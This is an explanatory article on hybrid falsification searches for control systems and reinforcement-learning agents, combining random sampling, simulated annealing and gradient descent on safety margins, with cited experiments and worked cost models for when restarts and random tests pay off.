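A hybrid search uses random sampling to explore widely and descent to make fast progress. Engineers who test control systems have built such searches since at least 2011, when Abbas and Fainekos designed a descent method to run inside a random global search in *Linear Hybrid System Falsification Through Descent*. *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives the usual reason for combining the two, which is that local search can handle large problems and global search ensures that the method converges.

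*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) contains the clearest comparison of a combined method with its parts. Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested neural networks that control physical systems. These networks had learned to imitate well-known controllers rather than to collect rewards, but the tester still has to find permitted conditions under which the system breaks a requirement.

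### A safety margin instead of a return

The search lowers a safety margin, which control engineers call robustness. The margin is positive if a run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows how far the run was from the dividing line. For cart-pole, a tester could define it as the smallest value that this expression takes during an episode:

min(1 − |angle| / 12, 1 − |position| / 2.4)

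Suppose the cart stays near the centre in two episodes, and the pole leans by at most 4 degrees in one and 11 degrees in the other. The agent earns the full 500 points in both episodes, but the margins are 0.67 and 0.08. The margin therefore decreases towards failures even where the return is constant.

The margin depends only on the worst moment of an episode, and a negative margin always means a failure. A low value may not, because a value function adds up rewards over the whole episode. The tester also measures the margin in an actual run, so the search cannot exploit a critic's errors, but it has to run the simulator at every step.

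Someone also has to write the requirement in terms of distances. These need comparable scales, so the cart-pole formula divides each distance by its limit. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes ForeSee, a tool that instead handles mixed scales by measuring distances for some parts of a requirement and treating the others as true or false.

### Descending along a simulated run

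The margin is hard to differentiate because it takes the minimum over many moments. Yaghoubi and Fainekos get around this by looking only at the critical time t*, when the run comes closest to breaking the requirement, and at z*, the nearest point that would break it. The descent then works as follows:

1. It simulates the system and calculates the margin, t* and z*. If the margin is negative, the search has succeeded.
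2. If the margin is lower than before, it keeps the new test case and increases the step size h. If not, it reduces h and tries the previous direction again.
3. At several moments up to t*, it approximates the system by a linear one. A matrix A(t) describes how a small change in the state affects the state's rate of change, and B(t) does the same for the input.
4. It starts with the gap λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*, where x is the state, and carries it backwards in time with dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ.
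5. It changes the starting state by −hλ(0) and the input at each moment by −hB(t)ᵀλ(t), clips both to their permitted ranges and returns to step 1.

The backward calculation shows how much each earlier moment contributed to the near miss. In a single-state system where disturbances decay at a rate of 0.5 per second, A is −0.5, so λ two seconds before the critical time t* is e⁻¹, or 37%, of its final size. The descent therefore changes the input less at that moment than just before t*.

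Yaghoubi and Fainekos call their method gray-box because it needs these linear approximations, which engineering software can supply, but does not need the equations or the network's weights. The method requires smooth networks, so it does not cover networks with ReLUs.

### Switching between sampling and descent

The main test was a steam condenser. A network had to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, while the steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01.

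Descent alone failed from three starting inputs, each with a constant flow. It lowered the margin from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, but never below zero.

The researchers then combined gradient descent with two global methods: uniform random sampling and simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse points less often as it runs. Descent begins when random sampling has failed to lower the margin 50 times in a row, or annealing has failed 30 times in a row. It ends after a set number of steps, or when the margin or the test case hardly changes. If descent ends without finding a violation, the global method takes over again, so the search leaves a local minimum by sampling elsewhere.

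Each method had 50 runs of up to 60 seconds.

| Method | Runs that found a violation | Average lowest margin | Average simulations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling and descent | 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Annealing and descent | 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 s |

Random sampling found no violations in about 30,000 simulations. If these were independent, then by the rule of three each had at most about a one in 10,000 chance of finding a violation. Random sampling would then need at least 1,000 seconds on average to find one, more than 60 times as long as the mixture.

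Part of this advantage may come from the inputs each method can produce. Descent can change the steam flow at every moment, while a random sampler builds the flow from a limited set of numbers and may never produce the patterns that cause a violation. The experiment does not include runs that start descent from random points immediately, so it does not show whether waiting for 50 unsuccessful samples helps. On a simpler system in the same paper, descent found a violation without any sampling.

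The descent steps were slow. A random simulation took about 0.1 seconds. At least 50 of the mixture's 87 simulations were random samples, so each of the others must have taken nearly 0.3 seconds on average, including the time spent on linear approximations.

Two years later, the researchers' tool used this mixture in a competition on one version of the steam condenser. It used random optimisation with adaptive restarts on all the other problems, according to Ernst and colleagues (2020) in *ARCH-COMP 2020*. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that the 2025 competition also included uniform random sampling as a baseline.

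### When descent needs a good start

The mixture was much less successful on a harder problem, steering a vehicle with two off-centre thrusters past two obstacles to a goal. In *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018), the search had to find 24 numbers that set the vehicle's starting position and thrusts. It was looking for a successful route rather than a failure, but the search works the same way.

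The forces on this vehicle change abruptly between zones. Gradient descent adjusts a route within a given sequence of zones and relies on annealing, the global search, to find a promising sequence first. The descent therefore started only when annealing found a margin below 2.5, rather than after a run of unsuccessful samples.

With 100 simulations per run, the mixture succeeded in 16 of 150 runs and annealing alone in 4. Such a difference would rarely arise by chance, but the mixture still failed in almost 90% of runs. Based on the reported percentages, its annealing stage reached the threshold for starting descent in only about 41 runs, of which 39% succeeded.

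A fixed threshold saves simulations when descent from most starting points would find no failure, but the tester has to know what margin counts as promising. With a rule based on unsuccessful samples, the tester doesn't need to know this, and a descent always starts eventually, though possibly from a poor starting point.

### Gradient-guided Monte Carlo sampling

A search can also mix the two within each step. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, treat failures as something to sample rather than a minimum to find. They draw test cases y from this distribution:

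p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^J(y)

Here J measures how badly the system performs, and p₀ measures how likely the conditions are in practice. Suppose one failure has a severity of J = 5 and a density under p₀ of 0.001, while another has a severity of J = 3 and a density of 0.1. Their weights are 0.15 and 2.0, so the sampler favours the milder but more plausible failure by about 14 to 1.

Each step follows the gradient and adds noise:

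y' = y + τ∇log p(y) + noise

The step size τ also sets the variance of the noise, 2τ. The sampler then accepts the new point y' with a probability that depends mainly on p(y')/p(y), and otherwise stays at y. Because it sometimes accepts a less severe case, it can leave a local optimum without restarting.

Dawson and Fan add two optional stages. Tempering multiplies J by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, so the search begins by sampling ordinary conditions and gradually concentrates on failures. Quenching turns off the noise for the last few rounds, leaving plain gradient steps.

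The researchers compared this method with plain gradient descent, with the same number of candidates and sampling budget for each. Each method alternated between finding failures and improving the system's design. They then ran 100,000 random test cases on the final designs. For a drone formation and a power grid, gradient descent wrongly indicated that every failure it had predicted was fixed, but the random cases still included many severe outcomes. Monte Carlo sampling predicted the worst outcomes accurately with or without gradients, so the wider coverage came from the sampling.

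The gradients mainly reduced the number of iterations the search needed, by up to half or slightly more. But they typically made each iteration take two to three times as long, so halving the number of iterations would save no time. Dawson and Fan report that the reduction in iterations was larger in problems with more dimensions and made up for the extra computation. However, they measured how quickly the repaired design improved, not how many tests it took to find a failure.

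The theory shows how the number of steps scales with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will finish in a reasonable time. Under certain assumptions, the number of steps grows only with about the square of the number of dimensions. But the full bound includes the factor e^(40LR²), where L limits how sharply the cost's gradient can change and R is the radius of the region in which the landscape may be irregular. If both equal 1, this factor is about 2 × 10^17.

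The method needs a differentiable simulator, but a version without gradients works if none is available. A follow-up, *RADIUM* (2024), found that sampling also helps with repairs, because its greater diversity led to better policies than gradient optimisation did.

### Choosing where descent begins

A hybrid search can also improve its starting points. In *Hill Climbing on Value Estimates for Search-control in Dyna*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2019) start from states the agent has recently visited and follow a Q-network's gradient. Their method, HC-Dyna, climbs towards high values because it is meant to choose useful states for training. A tester looking for failures would move towards low values instead.

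The researchers found that value surfaces can be very flat or very rugged, so they add noise to every step. They also scale the steps to the natural spread of each input. In mountain car, the position spans 1.8 units and the velocity only 0.14, and without scaling, the velocity quickly hit its limit. They store a new state only if it is far enough from the last one stored, which prevents long runs of nearly identical states.

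In a small grid world, the agent learned best when about half of its training examples came from climbing and half from replayed experience. A larger share of climbed states slightly sped up early learning but harmed it later. This supports mixing the two sources during training, where too narrow a set of states can distort what the network learns. Testers have a different reason to mix them, because the agent under test does not change.

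Another option is to train a generator to propose the starting points. In *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) trained an agent to build difficult mazes and roads. Its rewards came from quick-to-compute rules about what makes a scenario challenging, so training did not need the full simulator. The agent then generated part of the first population for a genetic algorithm.

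For a four-legged robot controlled by a trained agent, the resulting test suites were 20% more effective than those from a genetic algorithm without these seeds. For a lane-keeping car, the gain was about 12%. The method also found 23.6% more of the car's failures than one existing tool and 83.2% more than another, although those tools may differ from it in more than their starting points. Unlike Indago's failure seeds, the generated scenarios do not come from a log of the tested agent's failures, so the gain cannot come from replaying logged failures.

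In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimised maze layouts to cause failures in agents that navigate as well as people on average. They found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal, and the failures carried over to agents with quite different networks. A tester could therefore use mazes that defeated one agent as starting points for testing the next.

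### When restarts pay

Repeated descents are more efficient than random testing when they use less compute per failure found. If running an episode takes c units of compute and the failure rate is p, random testing uses c/p units per failure on average.

Now suppose that each descent starts from a new random point, takes k gradient steps at a cost of g each and ends with one episode to check the result. A share b of the starts reaches a low predicted value, and a share q of those low-value test cases truly fails. If the remaining descents find nothing, each attempt costs c + kg and succeeds with probability bq. The average cost per failure is:

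(c + kg) / (bq)

If p = 0.001, b = 0.2, q = 0.1, k = 50 and g = 0.01c, an attempt takes as much compute as 1.5 episodes and succeeds 2% of the time. Finding a failure therefore takes the compute of 75 episodes on average, compared with 1,000 for random testing. If the critic is poor and q is only 0.001, it takes the compute of 7,500 episodes.

Restarts save time when bq is greater than p(1 + kg/c). In this example, q has to exceed 0.0075, which is 7.5 times the failure rate of random cases. Restarts can therefore save time even if more than 99% of the cases the critic rates as bad do not fail.

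The tester can save more computation by checking the critic's estimate before running the episode. If the tester runs an episode only when the descent reaches a low value, each attempt takes kg + bc, and the computation per failure drops from the equivalent of 75 episodes to 35.

The amount of computation in a gradient step matters just as much. If each step requires a simulation, g is at least c. With the other numbers unchanged, an attempt then takes at least 51 episodes and finding a failure takes at least 2,550, so random testing needs fewer. Descent was still practical with such steps on the steam condenser because its attempts succeeded far more often than 2% of the time.

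A learned model of the system can reduce the computation needed for gradient steps. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) runs a local optimiser on such a model, then tests the result on the real system and adds the new run to the training data. Sometimes the optimiser does not converge, but its unfinished answer still causes a failure. The reported results exclude these failures, which makes sense when evaluating a method, but a developer would still want to see them.

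### Reserving some tests for random sampling

A tester rarely knows q in advance. One protection is to make each test random with probability e and guided otherwise. Whatever the guided tests do, every test then has at least probability ep of finding a failure. The probability that the first n tests find none is at most (1 − ep)^n. Adding this up over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an upper limit on the expected number of tests up to the first failure:

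1 + (1 − ep) + (1 − ep)² + … = 1/(ep)

With p = 0.001, the limit is 5,000 tests if a fifth of them are random and 2,000 if half are. The limit holds even if the critic is completely misleading or every descent ends at the same harmless minimum.

The next table shows the expected compute needed to find a failure, measured in episodes and including gradient steps, for the same p, b, k and g as before.

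| Share of random tests | Good critic (q = 0.1) | Poor critic (q = 0.001) | Useless critic (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 7,500 | never finds one |
| 20% | 86 | 3,889 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 119 | 2,083 | 2,500 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Making a fifth of the tests random adds only 11 episodes if the critic is good and saves thousands if it is poor. An even split adds more episodes with a good critic but protects much better against a poor one. The steam condenser search had this protection when it included random sampling, since at least 57% of its simulations were then random.

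It is difficult to choose one method beforehand, because which one finds more failures can depend on the scenario. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding manoeuvres by one car that make the cars behind it crash into each other. One was an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts its random draws towards the most dangerous ones so far. In 1,000 simulations with a single lane, sampling found about 528 crashes and the trained adversary found 104. With several lanes, the adversary found 155 and sampling found 118.

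The adversary's simulations also took two to three times as long. Per second of simulation, sampling found about ten times as many crashes with one lane and 2.5 times as many with several. Chang and colleagues did not test combining the methods, but a tester who split the time between them would have avoided relying entirely on the weaker one in either scenario.

### Repeated minima

These costs count every failure, including repeats. If only a share u of the failures that descent finds are new, the cost per new failure rises to:

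(c + kg) / (bqu)

Suppose that each successful descent leads to one of four failures, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. Ten successful descents find an average of 2.6 different failures, and 100 find 3.6. Once the three common failures are known, u is 0.01, so at 75 episodes per success, finding the fourth takes another 7,500 episodes on average.

Random testing may find the fourth failure sooner than descent. Descent's chance of finding a particular failure is proportional to the share of starts from which the gradient leads to it, while random testing's chance is proportional to the share of starts that fail in that way, which can be very different. If the fourth failure accounts for 30% of the failures in random tests, random testing finds it after about 3,300 episodes, even though it takes much longer than descent to find the first failure.

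More restarts from the same distribution do not change these probabilities, but added noise can, as can rules that favour new cases, such as DRLFuzz's coverage rule or the behaviour cells of quality-diversity search. A tester can also track u during the search and move more of the budget to random sampling as u falls. In this example, if every random failure were new, random testing would become the more efficient way to find new failures once u dropped below 7.5%.
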